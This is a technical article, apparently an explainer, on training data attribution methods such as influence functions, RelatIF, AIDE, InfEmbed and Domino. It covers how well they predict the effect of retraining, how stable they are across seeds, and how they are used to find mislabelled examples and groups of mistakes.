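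The match also depended on the test image. For LeNet, an early digit-recognition network with 44,000 parameters, the correlation was 0.83 for the highest-loss MNIST image but 0.28 for the median one. People investigating a mistake usually start from a high-loss case, so the higher correlations may be more relevant to them. Weight decay didn't always help. For VGG13, another deep image network, the correlation on the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image was 0.67 with weight decay and 0.79 without it.

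The worst results came from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, where the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. But the retraining results were unreliable here too. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes through the complete dataset, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect that stands out against a change of that size, so the low correlations on ImageNet are weak evidence against the scores.

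### The quantity that influence functions estimate

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) identifies five sources of the mismatch between the scores and the results of retraining. The three largest come from comparing the scores with the wrong kind of retraining.

One reason influence scores can differ from the results of retraining is the starting point. Many sets of parameters fit a neural network's training data about equally well, and retraining from scratch can end at a different set from the original. The influence function describes only small movements around the current parameters. Bae and colleagues call this mismatch the warm-start gap. A "warm start" is retraining that begins from the current parameters.

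Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty. The resulting difference is called the proximity gap.

The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Retraining then changes the model partly because it trains for longer. In the earlier four-point example, removing the correct point (1, 1) lowers the fully trained θ from 0.556 to 0.529. But if the original training had stopped at θ = 0.3, retraining to the minimum without that point would raise θ to 0.529. The point would seem to have been lowering θ, even though the rise came entirely from the extra training.

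The two remaining sources are errors in the calculation. Linearization error comes from treating curved functions as straight, and solver error comes from approximating the inverse Hessian. In most of the networks tested, both were much smaller than the three gaps.

Bae and colleagues therefore defined a quantity that leaves out the three gaps, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ are the parameters at which training stopped, the PBRF for an example z is the θ that minimizes

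(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training set. D is a Bregman divergence, a loss-dependent measure of the difference between two predictions. For the loss in the four-point example, it is half the squared difference. The second term rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters near θˢ. The PBRF describes how the current model would change if it had to forget z while otherwise predicting much as before. In the example where training stopped at 0.3, the PBRF with no damping lowers θ to 0.26 when (1, 1) is removed, which is the right direction.

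To compare the quantities, Bae and colleagues trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST and, for each network, removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the influence estimates and each alternative.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
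| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, each retraining figure is imprecise, but the contrast with the PBRF is clear in every network. The ordering was in some cases less accurate than these figures suggest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.52 for LeNet. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between network depth and the size of the gaps.

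"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" concludes that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), and that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. This seems right for someone who wants to know which examples the current model depends on. It is less reassuring for someone deciding which examples to delete before training a new model, because the scores fail to predict the effect of retraining.

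### Results that change from run to run

Training involves random choices, including the initial parameters and the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so runs with different seeds produce different models from the same data. An example can therefore look influential in one run and unimportant in another.

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) measured how much the scores change. Karthikeyan and Søgaard trained small networks to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s with 1,000 MNIST images, and As from Bs with about 800 CoMNIST images. They scored every training image for each of 200 test images, first with single models and then averaging over 20 models with different seeds. The table shows how well two independent sets of scores agreed on MNIST. The overlap is the share of images in the top tenth of one ranking that are also in the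 top tenth of the other, which would be about 10% by chance.

| Method | Correlation, single models | Correlation, averages of 20 | Overlap, single models | Overlap, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.24 | 0.60 | 17% | 26% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 29% | 29% |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.81 | 0.94 | 62% | 82% |
| Representer points | 0.90 | 1.00 | 68% | 93% |
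| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.93 | 1.00 | 62% | 89% |

Leave-one-out retraining measures the quantity that the other scores are supposed to estimate, but on CoMNIST its scores had almost no correlation between runs, even after averaging. Karthikeyan and Søgaard argue that it is therefore a poor standard for judging other methods. But 20 runs may have been too few. These networks classified at least 95% of cases correctly, so removing one image probably changed the loss very little, and random variation could easily hide the change. If the runs are independent, averaging 20 of them reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5, and averaging 100 reduces it by a factor of 10.

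Measuring the effect of a single example takes a lot of computing. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 training texts from a small language model's training data, using 50 seeds. For each seed, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one text missing from each, a total of 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed started from the same parameters and saw the data in the same order. It also chose the 50 texts at random before computing any scores, so the comparison covered unimportant examples as well as highly ranked ones.

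*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* separates the randomness in the scores from the randomness in the retrained models. Either can lower the correlation between the scores and the retraining results, so averaging the scores alone isn't enough. All test cases for a retrained model share its random variation, so adding test cases is a poor substitute for training more models.

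Stable scores can also be consistently wrong. Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested this by adding a small mark to 100 images of 0 and labelling them as 1s, so that the network would learn to classify marked 0s as 1s. The altered training images should then be the main supporting examples for marked test images. On MNIST, every method identified them when its scores were averaged over 20 models. On CoMNIST, only TracIn and gradient cosine similarity did. Representer points failed there, despite being among the most stable methods. Averaged TracIn scores performed best overall, so it is worth averaging over several models when there is enough compute.

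### Testing whether an effect exceeds the noise

Data points with the same average effect on accuracy can still differ in ways that matter when deciding which to delete. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two harmful data points. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run. Removing the second raises it by one point in a tenth of runs and does nothing in the rest. A team that will retrain only once should probably remove the first, while a team that will train many models and keep the best has more to gain from removing the second.

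Panda and colleagues instead define influence through a statistical test. Given many models trained with an example and many trained without it, the example is influential if it is easy to tell from a model's output which group the model came from. They measure this with a number, μ, which is the distance between the centres of two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 that are as hard to tell apart as the two groups. If μ is 1, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the example's removal only 26% of the time. If μ is 3, the test would detect it 91% of the time. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect.

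Training hundreds of models for each example would be impractical, so the f-INE method estimates μ from a single run. At many points during training, it measures how closely the gradient of a random batch containing the example aligns with the test case's gradient, then does the same for a batch without the example. It then compares the two distributions. Using a single run makes the calculation about as fast as TracIn's, but variation during one run is only a proxy for variation between runs.

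In a test with 20% of MNIST labels changed at random, f-INE found wrong labels about as well as TracIn. Its recall was on average 4% better than influence functions' and 14% better than TRAK's. It had a clearer advantage when Panda and colleagues added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data of a language model with eight billion parameters. The top fifth of its ranking contained more than 60% of these instructions, compared with 44% for a variant of TracIn. Its scores also varied 64% less between runs, although this figure comes from only three seeds.

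The opposite approach is to hold the random choices fixed and study one particular model. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) fixes the initial parameters and the data order, so that the output depends only on the weights of the training examples. If every training step is also smooth, software can compute the exact derivative of the output through the whole training process. The researchers found that the accuracy of the resulting predictions still depended on how they trained the model. This approach suits developers who want to know why a deployed model made a certain mistake and can reproduce its training. They cannot use it to determine whether a model trained with another seed would make the same mistake.

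### When many examples teach the same thing

Even without randomness, leave-one-out retraining can make duplicated examples look unimportant, as in the earlier case of two identical photographs. The problem grows with the number of copies. Suppose the four-point dataset contained ten copies of the wrong point (2, −2) instead of one. Least squares would then give θ = −0.48 instead of the correct slope of 1. Removing one copy would raise θ by only 0.04, but removing all ten would raise it by 1.48, more than three times the combined effect of removing each copy separately. The standard influence score for a group is the sum of its members' scores, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains, so it would predict a rise of only 0.38.

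Scores that estimate the effect of removing a single example can miss systematic errors, because these errors tend to repeat. An isolated wrong label conflicts with the correct examples around it, so removing it can have a visible effect. If annotators make the same mistake a thousand times, each wrong label may appear harmless because the others remain when it is removed.

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They asked how much each generated image would change if any one unit of training data had been missing. A unit could be a single image, all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. They call the largest such change the image's counterfactual radius. A small radius means no single unit was responsible for the image.

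Calculating the effect of removing each unit of training data by ordinary retraining would require a new model for every unit. Dai and Gifford instead trained several diffusion models on different, overlapping parts of the data and averaged their outputs. To remove a unit, they dropped every model trained on it. They assigned each unit to a different combination of models, with the same number of models in each combination, so that after they removed one unit, each other unit still had at least one model trained on it. Twenty models are enough for 184,756 such combinations. Unlike an influence score, this method removes the data's effect completely.

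Across 24 of these ensembles, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the average radius shrank as the training set grew, approximately following a power law. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. On logarithmic scales, training set size explained 85% of the variation in radius when they measured changes in pixels and 59% when they measured changes in what the image depicts. The pattern held for people and artists as well as single images.

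Dai and Gifford tested whether the radius shrinks only because a single image makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset. They divided MNIST into 96 units and increased the amount of data while always removing one unit. The radius still shrank. To check that the effect did not come from their unusual models, they also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, nearly all with one image missing, on sets of 256 and 1,024 digits. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.

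Because of attribution decay, a training example's similarity to a model's output is poor evidence that the example caused that output. For one image generated by a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match in the training set was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work from the set left the image largely unchanged.

Dai and Gifford suspect that the features a model learns are repeated across many examples in a large dataset. Because this redundancy is in the data, they expect other kinds of models to show the same decay, but they did not test classifiers. If this explanation is right, a typical prediction from a classifier trained on many similar photographs should rarely depend on any one of them. A classifier also chooses among only a few classes, so a small change in probability often leaves its prediction the same. Unusual cases with few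 similar training examples should be easier to trace. Dai and Gifford cite evidence that even very large image generators occasionally produce near copies of individual training images.

Researchers also disagree about what "influence" should mean. In MIT's *When AI art has no author*, Dai reasons that a piece of data did not affect an output if removing it changes nothing. Karthikeyan and Søgaard consider a classifier whose boundary changes little if either of two neighbouring points is removed, but moves if both are. They think it is misleading to call those points uninfluential. Their view is more useful for cleaning data, since a reviewer wants to find both points if both are wrong. Dai and Gifford's results concern single units and do not rule out tracing an output to a larger set of examples.

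### Designing a removal test

The removal test introduced earlier avoids some of these difficulties by deleting a whole set of flagged examples, which usually has a larger effect than deleting one. It is the most practical way to check a ranking, but whether the result is convincing depends on how researchers run the test.

Anyone who checks the scores by retraining should train from scratch with several seeds. Suppose a classifier's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points between runs, and deleting the flagged examples raises it by 0.2 points more than deleting random ones. With one run of each kind, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, so the gain could easily be luck. With 20 runs of each kind, the standard error of the average difference falls to about 0.1 points, and a gain of 0.2 is reasonably good evidence of a real effect.

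Each run of the control should delete a new random selection. *Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that accuracy varied more after random deletions than after deletions of the highest-scoring examples. In the image-generation experiments in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), random deletion alone lowered the similarity between the original and regenerated images by about 2% to 3%. Without a control, researchers would credit that change to their scoring method. If most of the flagged examples belong to one class, the random sets should have the same mix of classes, because making a class rarer can itself change the predictions.

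Influence scores are worth the gradient and Hessian calculations only if they do better than a baseline that takes little compute. For explaining one prediction, the natural baseline is to delete the training images closest to the one being classified, as measured in an existing image model's internal representation. For finding wrong labels across a dataset, it is to delete the examples with the highest loss.

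Researchers also have to choose how many examples to delete. Deleting too few may have no visible effect because similar examples remain, and deleting too many may damage the model whichever examples they choose, so it helps to try several amounts. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* tried several amounts between 1% and 5% of CIFAR-10 and found that the results improved as the amount increased but possibly levelled off above 3%. It also reports the size of the change separately from how reliably the change exceeds the random control, because a method can beat the control in nearly every run while changing the output only slightly.

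A method that deleted the same important examples every time could pass the removal test by damaging the whole model, without explaining any particular output. When the aim is to explain individual predictions, the deleted sets should therefore differ between cases. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) checked this for several scoring methods and found that the sets for different generated images usually shared 2% to 7% of their examples, compared with 2% for random sets.

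Passing a well-designed removal test is strong evidence that the flagged set as a whole affects models trained in that way more than a random set does. The set may still include many irrelevant examples, and the examples may be ranked in the wrong order. A large effect does not mean that the examples are faulty, since deleting the only correct photographs of a rare animal would also change a classifier considerably. It is better evidence of a fault if removing the examples improves accuracy on test cases that were not used in the scoring.

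## From one misclassified case to a pattern of misclassifications

An influence score explains one prediction at a time, but a fault in the training data usually causes many mistakes. An investigator can start from a single mistake and look for what its influential training examples have in common. They can also compare the influential examples for all the mistakes at once and group the mistakes that depend on the same examples.

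### A hospital model that misjudged children

Koh and Liang started from a single mistake by a model that predicts whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals, half of whom had returned. Each record had 127 features, including test results, length of stay and an indicator for children under ten.

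The data contained 24 children, 3 of whom had returned to hospital. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, which raised the return rate among children from 12.5% to 75%. The resulting model misclassified many of the children in the test set.

They first looked for the cause in the model's coefficients, as analysts often do with a logistic regression. This did not help, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the child indicator.

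They then picked a random child that the model had misclassified and scored every training patient's influence on that prediction. The four remaining children had the most influence, each 30 to 40 times as much as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned to hospital supported the wrong prediction, and the one who had not returned opposed it.

The inverse Hessian explains why four records had so much influence. In a logistic regression, a patient adds to the loss's curvature along a coefficient only if the matching feature is not zero. The child indicator is nonzero for only four patients, compared with about 10,000 for an indicator that applies to half the patients. Ignoring any penalty on the coefficients, the loss is therefore roughly 2,500 times flatter along the child coefficient, so extra weight on one child moves that coefficient a long way.

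Koh and Liang also calculated which features made the four children influential. A variant of their formula gives the rate at which the test loss would change if the features of a training example z changed slightly:

−∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂)

The last term is how fast the gradient for z changes with each of its features x. For the four children, the child indicator contributed a large part of the influence. Breaking the influence down by feature is useful with tables, where a reader would otherwise have to compare 127 columns by eye.

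The case shows how the method works, but it was an easy test. Koh and Liang planted the fault, knew that it affected children, and started with a child. If they had started with a misclassified adult, the four children would probably not have stood out, because the child indicator is zero for an adult, which makes the adult's gradient zero for that coefficient. Anyone who already suspected age could also have found the problem by tabulating readmission rates by age group.

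### Reading the examples behind a wrong prediction

Influential examples are easier to interpret if you check both whether each one supports the prediction and whether its label matches the predicted class. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) uses these two checks to sort influential examples into four kinds.

| Kind | Effect on the prediction | Label | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
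| Support | Supports it | The predicted class | The case resembles these examples |
| Support by contrast | Supports it | Another class | The case lacks what the model associates with these examples |
| Oppose | Opposes it | Another class | The case may belong with these examples instead |
| Oppose by contrast | Opposes it | The predicted class | The case differs from these members of the predicted class |

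With two classes, switching from the predicted label to the true one reverses the signs of the scores but doesn't change their ranking by absolute value. If the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9, the scores also become nine times as large.

The support examples are where to look for wrong labels. If the model mistook a fish for a dog, a training photograph of a fish labelled "dog" is an obvious possible cause. The oppose examples usually show correctly labelled fish for comparison.

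If the support examples have correct labels and resemble the misclassified case, the model has probably confused two similar-looking classes. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) gives the example of a network that classified a red truck as a car. The training images that most supported this mistake were red cars of a similar shade and shape. Deleting those images would make little sense, but adding more red trucks might help.

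A group that is missing or underrepresented in the training data produces a different pattern. A few examples score far higher than the rest and share a trait with the misclassified case, while almost none of the opposing examples have that trait. In the hospital model, for example, there are three children among the supporting examples and one among the opposing examples. The next step is to count how many training examples in each class have the trait, which can show whether the problem is a lack of data or a real difference between the classes.

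All four kinds of example helped explain why a classifier had labelled a photograph of a fish "dog". People appeared in all the support and oppose examples but not in the support-by-contrast examples, which showed fish. Nematov and colleagues inferred that the training set had more photographs of people with dogs than of people with fish, and that the model had therefore learned to treat a person as a sign of a dog. They then found other misclassified fish photographs that contained people. This makes the explanation plausible, although counting the people in each class's training photographs would provide stronger evidence.

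Sometimes the examples show a labelling convention. A spam classifier correctly labelled a joke about old ladies with tattoos as spam, and the main examples supporting that prediction included similar jokes with the same label. Someone who disagrees with that convention would have to relabel all jokes of this kind.

Datamodels are less suitable for this kind of reading when a case is ambiguous, because they average over many networks. In the AIDE experiments, about 20% of those networks disagreed with the model being investigated, so the listed examples could explain the class the model had rejected.

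### Why the same examples keep appearing

These readings assume that the list is specific to the case, but often it is not. Barshan and colleagues found the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places in these lists. On average, the model gave the labels of these images a probability of just 0.51. In a logistic regression on MNIST, the average for each test image's most helpful training image was 0.17, so the model must have misclassified most of these training images.

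Such examples are often called class outliers. They are training examples with a high loss, usually because they are mislabeled or resemble more than one class. They rank so high partly because the influence formula includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to an example's own label.

Geometry also explains why an outlier can outrank much more relevant images for many unrelated test cases. A training example's influence is the distance it moves the parameters, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that movement and the test gradient (and by the length of the test gradient, which is the same for every training example). If a typical image moves the parameters by 1 unit and an outlier moves them by 10, the outlier scores 2 with a cosine of 0.2, while the typical image scores 0.9 with a cosine of 0.9.

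In an experiment with photographs of dogs and fish, Nematov and colleagues used influence functions to list ten examples for each test image. For two random test images, the number of shared examples divided by the number of distinct examples across both lists averaged 0.16, which corresponds to about three shared examples out of ten.

Representer points also repeat within a class for text, as they did for the images described earlier. Sui and colleagues show two positive film reviews that received the same three supporting reviews in the same order. Such a list may help show how the model recognises positive reviews in general, but it can't show why the model misjudged one of them.

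A variant of representer points gave each review its own list of supporting reviews. One review and all three of its supporting reviews began with the word "This". The model may have been relying on the opening word, but many reviews begin that way, so three examples are weak evidence.

### Relative influence

RelatIF, short for relative influence, makes class outliers less likely to be selected. It finds the training example that would change the test loss most within a fixed limit on the total change to the model.

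If extra weight ε on example z moves the parameters by −εH⁻¹∇L(z), limiting the movement to a distance δ means that ε can be at most δ/‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖. Multiplying the influence by this largest allowed weight, and dropping δ because it is the same for every example, gives

relative influence = I(z, z_test) / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖

For a given test case, this method ranks training examples by the cosine between the test gradient and the parameter change each example causes, so outliers no longer rank high just because they move the parameters far. Another version limits the change in the model's losses instead, and divides the influence by the square root of the example's self-influence. In the earlier four-point example, this gives every point a score with a magnitude of 0.21, because with only one parameter, the division removes every difference between points except whether they help or hurt.

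On CIFAR-10, RelatIF filled the same 50,000 places with about 26,500 distinct images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of about 0.92. The lists shared less than 6% of their images with a search by pixel distance, so they were not simply nearest neighbours.

For a model that classifies surnames by language, ordinary influence functions explained the prediction for the Russian name Vasyukov with Russian names that the model mistook for Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai. RelatIF returned Russian names ending in "kov", which explain the prediction much better. The first list is still useful for inspecting the data because it shows a group of names that the model misclassifies.

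Barshan and colleagues also tested the scores by retraining a logistic regression on MNIST without the top example for each of 100 test images. The average effect on the test loss was 0.0106 for influence functions and about 0.0085 for RelatIF, a difference well within the margin of error. But removing the top RelatIF example moved the parameters only about a tenth as far as removing the top influence-function example, so the RelatIF examples were more specific to the test image, with little apparent reduction in their effect on the loss. Removing the nearest neighbour changed the test loss by 0.0048, and with only 100 test images even this is hard to distinguish from the other results.

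### The cost of removing outliers

Class outliers can be what an investigator needs to see. To test this, Nematov and colleagues planted three labelling rules in a collection of text messages. Under these rules, messages in French were spam, as were messages of under 30 characters with a question mark, and messages with four digits in a row were legitimate. About a fifth of the messages covered by each rule had the opposite label.

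They then explained the model's predictions for test messages that fitted a rule. Ideally, the supporting examples should follow the rule and the opposing examples should break it. The table gives the share of examples that did so, with supporting examples before the slash and opposing examples after it.

| Method | French messages | Short questions | Four digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% / 90% | 88% / 80% | 90% / 87% |
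| Influence functions | 93% / 91% | 52% / 74% | 85% / 86% |
| Datamodels | 90% / 80% | 83% / 48% | 76% / 73% |
| RelatIF | 59% / 25% | 22% / 10% | 31% / 15% |
| TracIn | 22% / 30% | 29% / 38% | 37% / 31% |

RelatIF did badly because it ranks high-loss messages lower, and the inconsistent labels had given the relevant messages a high loss. This matters for finding faults because inconsistent labelling is itself a fault.

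AIDE first keeps only the examples whose influence scores are far outside the middle half of the distribution. From each of the four kinds, it then chooses a few that have a strong influence, are close to the case in the model's internal representation, and differ from one another, so that near-identical messages don't fill the list.

AIDE clearly beat ordinary influence functions on the short questions, but the two were close on the other rules. Its designers set the weights for influence, similarity and variety by trial and error, which may have favoured it. They tested it with only two classes, and adding more would complicate the idea of an example from "another class". Most of the 33 people they surveyed said the examples helped them understand a wrong prediction, but the survey did not test whether they could identify its cause.

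Barshan and colleagues suggest that someone with suspect data may want to see both the ordinary and the relative lists. This seems sensible because the relative list is better for understanding a particular mistake, while the ordinary list shows which unusual training examples affect the model as a whole.

### Grouping mistakes that have the same cause

Reading the lists one at a time is impractical for hundreds of mistakes, and the hospital case shows that the findings can depend heavily on the starting point. Slice discovery methods instead search a labelled test set for groups of cases, called slices, that share a characteristic and on which the model does badly. They use test cases because a network often fits its training examples almost perfectly, so its few mistakes on them are a poor guide to how it will fail on new data.

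*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) groups cases by what they depict and how the model classified them. It uses a separate network that represents images and text in the same space, so a photograph of a dog lies close to the word "dog". It then fits a statistical model that groups cases with similar representations, true labels and predictions. Because the space also contains text, Domino can suggest a description for each group.

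*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) presents InfEmbed, a method that aims to group mistakes that are "wrong for the same reason". It defines the reason for a mistake as the set of influences from the training data.

It starts by giving each test case a vector with one influence score for every training example. Suppose three mistakes have the vectors (5, 4, 0), (6, 5, 1) and (0, 1, 7). The squared distance between the first two is 3, while their squared distances from the third are 83 and 88. The first two mistakes depend on much the same training examples, so they belong in the same group even if the test images look different.

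With a million training examples, each vector would have a million entries, so InfEmbed compresses them. It uses 500 Hessian-vector products to approximate the Hessian and keeps the 100 directions in which the loss curves most. If the columns of M are these directions and λ contains the curvature along each, the influence embedding of an example z is

μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z)

Each embedding is the gradient along each direction divided by the square root of the curvature. The dot product of a training embedding and a test embedding equals the approximate influence score with the sign reversed, because Wang and colleagues count an influence as positive when it lowers the loss. In the four-point example, the embeddings are 2.93 for the wrong point and −0.21 for the test case, and their product is −0.61.

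Wang and colleagues prove that test cases with similar embeddings have similar vectors of influences, so they can group the embeddings without computing the full vectors. They use K-means, which assigns each case to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

Choosing K can be difficult, so a variant called InfEmbed-Rule lets the user specify what counts as a problem group, such as one with at least 25 cases and an accuracy of 40% or less. It keeps splitting groups until they meet the rule or become too small.

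The last step is to find the training examples behind each group. InfEmbed adds up the embeddings of the group's test cases and finds the training examples whose dot product with the sum is most negative. Wang and colleagues call these examples opponents because they raise the loss on the true labels. Where the model misclassified a test case, they usually support the wrong prediction.

The formula also shows what kinds of mistakes end up together. If only the last layer counts and the curvature is ignored, the similarity of two cases is

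(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (f · f′)

where y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, p contains the predicted probabilities, and f contains the internal features. Suppose the model mistakes a cat for a dog with a probability of 0.9 and gives "cat" the other 0.1. Its error vector y − p is then 0.9 for "cat" and −0.9 for "dog". Multiplying this by the vector for another such mistake gives 1.62, while a dog mistaken for a cat gives −1.62. InfEmbed therefore tends to separate the two kinds of confusion even when the animals look alike.

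A confusion matrix, which counts how often the model mistakes each class for each other class, gives part of this information with almost no computation. InfEmbed is most useful when it separates several causes of one kind of confusion or links confusions that involve different classes.

### Results on planted faults

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings, now part of the dcbench benchmark, from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, they planted a rare subclass, a correlation between the label and another feature, or extra wrong labels in one subclass. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

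Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino on dcbench. The table shows what share of the ten top-ranked cases in the discovered slice belonged to the planted slice, on average.

| Data | Fault | Domino | InfEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | Rare subclass | 40% | 65% |
| Natural images | Correlation | 45% | 55% |
| Natural images | Wrong labels | 60% | 67% |
| Medical images | Rare subclass | 39% | 57% |
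| Medical images | Correlation | 60% | 62% |
| Medical images | Wrong labels | 58% | 73% |
| Brain recordings | Rare subclass | 60% | 64% |
| Brain recordings | Correlation | 55% | 65% |
| Brain recordings | Wrong labels | 90% | 81% |

InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine comparisons, with the largest gains on rare subclasses in images. This is encouraging because its compression could hide small groups. The compression keeps the directions with the most curvature, whereas the four children in the hospital data stood out because the loss was so flat along their coefficient. But the rare subclasses in dcbench made up 1% to 10% of a class, a far larger share than four patients in 20,000.

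Wang and colleagues also report that InfEmbed's groups were more coherent than Domino's. This result is less informative because they measured coherence by the same distances that InfEmbed tries to minimize.

On SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial images with planted blind spots, InfEmbed found 91% of the blind spots. PlaneSpot, which groups cases by the network's last-layer features and confidence, found 85%, and Domino found 64%. However, 15% of InfEmbed's discoveries were false, compared with 7% for each of the other two methods.

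In another experiment with planted faults, Wang and colleagues trained a network to estimate age groups from bone X-rays. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image in the mid-puberty class and left the test images unchanged. For each mark, the worst slice consisted of mid-puberty test images, and about 80% of its top 50 opponents were marked training images.

Mid-puberty training images made the model worse at recognizing mid-puberty because it had learned from them to associate the class with a mark. An unmarked image therefore looked like a member of another class. In AIDE's terms, the training images supported the wrong prediction by contrast. But every training image in that class had the mark, so a reader could not tell from the list alone whether the mark or something else about the class was responsible, and still had to notice the mark and suspect it.

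### Case studies without planted faults

The clearest results on ordinary data come from a BERT language model that sorts news articles into four categories. It made 475 mistakes on the test set, and nine of InfEmbed's groups contained 92% of them. In one group of 45 business articles, all classified as world news, the articles closest to the group's centre mentioned places such as Britain, Nigeria and the Ivory Coast. The model may have learned to treat the name of a country as a sign of world news.

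In another group of 139 articles, most were labelled as science and technology, but the model classified them as business. Typical articles were about companies such as Google and Intel, including a report on Intel's profits. These test labels are doubtful, and the model's answer may be just as good. Grouping the mistakes makes it easier to see that the categories may overlap, since a single ambiguous article could look like an accident.

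Wang and colleagues also applied InfEmbed-Rule to a network trained on ImageNet and found 25 slices with an overall accuracy of 35%. In one, the model often mistook sidewinders for horned vipers, which look similar, and the main opponents were photographs of horned vipers. A more unusual slice combined vine snakes and analogue clocks. Its opponents came from various classes, but all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. A confusion matrix would not have linked these mistakes. The search also revealed that two ImageNet classes referred to the same kind of swimsuit.

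However, Wang and colleagues searched for the ImageNet opponents among the test images, reasoning that the test and training images come from the same source. The network never trained on the test images, so they can illustrate what confused it but could not have caused its mistakes. Someone who wanted to correct the training set would have to repeat the search among the training images.

InfEmbed was less helpful on a small set of chest X-rays, where a model for detecting COVID-19 misclassified 25 of 107 test images. InfEmbed put 11 of the misclassified images into two small groups and the other 14 in a large group of mostly correct cases. A layperson could not easily see how the groups differed, so Wang and colleagues compared the patients' other diagnoses. Many of the false alarms involved pneumonia or other lung diseases, but the groups were too small to support firm conclusions.

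InfEmbed can group only mistakes that occur in the test set. If a hospital's test data contained no children, InfEmbed could not reveal that the model misclassified them.

### Later methods

More recent methods have improved on Domino without using influence scores. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) link each test case to its nearest neighbours and search for a group with both a high loss and many internal links. On dcbench, between 47% and 61% of the ten highest-ranking cases in their slices were correctly included, depending on the fault, which was 9 to 11 percentage points better than Domino. Their comparison did not include InfEmbed, and Domino's scores differ between their paper and that of Wang and colleagues, so the two papers' results can't be combined to rank InfEmbed against their method.

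They also criticize benchmarks that score a method only by whether it recovers a planted slice. A trained model may have other weaknesses, and a method that finds one of them gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by including simulated models whose other mistakes were random.

*HiBug2* (2025) first generates visual attributes relevant to the task, then searches for combinations of them on which the model often fails, so each slice comes with a description. Many earlier methods instead group the mistakes first and then have a person or a captioning model describe each group. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares its method with HiBug2, Domino and two others, but again not with InfEmbed.

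It is therefore unclear whether influence embeddings are still among the best ways to find groups of mistakes. They lead directly to training examples, whereas a slice found by visual similarity only shows where the model fails. But the two approaches can be combined, because influence scores can be added across test cases. An investigator can take a slice found by any of these methods, sum each training example's scores over the test cases in the slice, and examine the training examples with the highest totals.

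## Finding mislabelled examples

Teams can search for wrong labels without any test cases by using self-influence, which measures a training example's effect on its own loss. They score the whole training set and check the labels from the highest score down. This works well for scattered random errors, but there is much less evidence that it finds the errors annotators actually make.

### Why wrong labels and rare examples both score high

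The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains self-influence in terms of what else in the training set keeps an example's loss low. The model would fit a typical photograph of a cat well even without training on it, because the training set contains many similar photographs. If the same photograph is labelled "dog", training on the other cats makes the model less likely to predict that label, and only training on the photograph itself makes it more likely. Its self-influence is therefore high. A correctly labelled photograph of an unusual breed may also have high self-influence, because there may be no similar examples in the training set.

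The formula for logistic regression separates these two causes. If p is the probability that the model gives to an example's own label, x is its list of features and H is the Hessian, then

self-influence = (1 − p)² · xᵀH⁻¹x

The first factor is large when the model fits the label badly. The second is large when the example has features that few others share, like the child indicator in the hospital data. This is why the correct point (3, 3) ranked second in the earlier four-point example. The table compares self-influence with the loss for five emails, using invented numbers.

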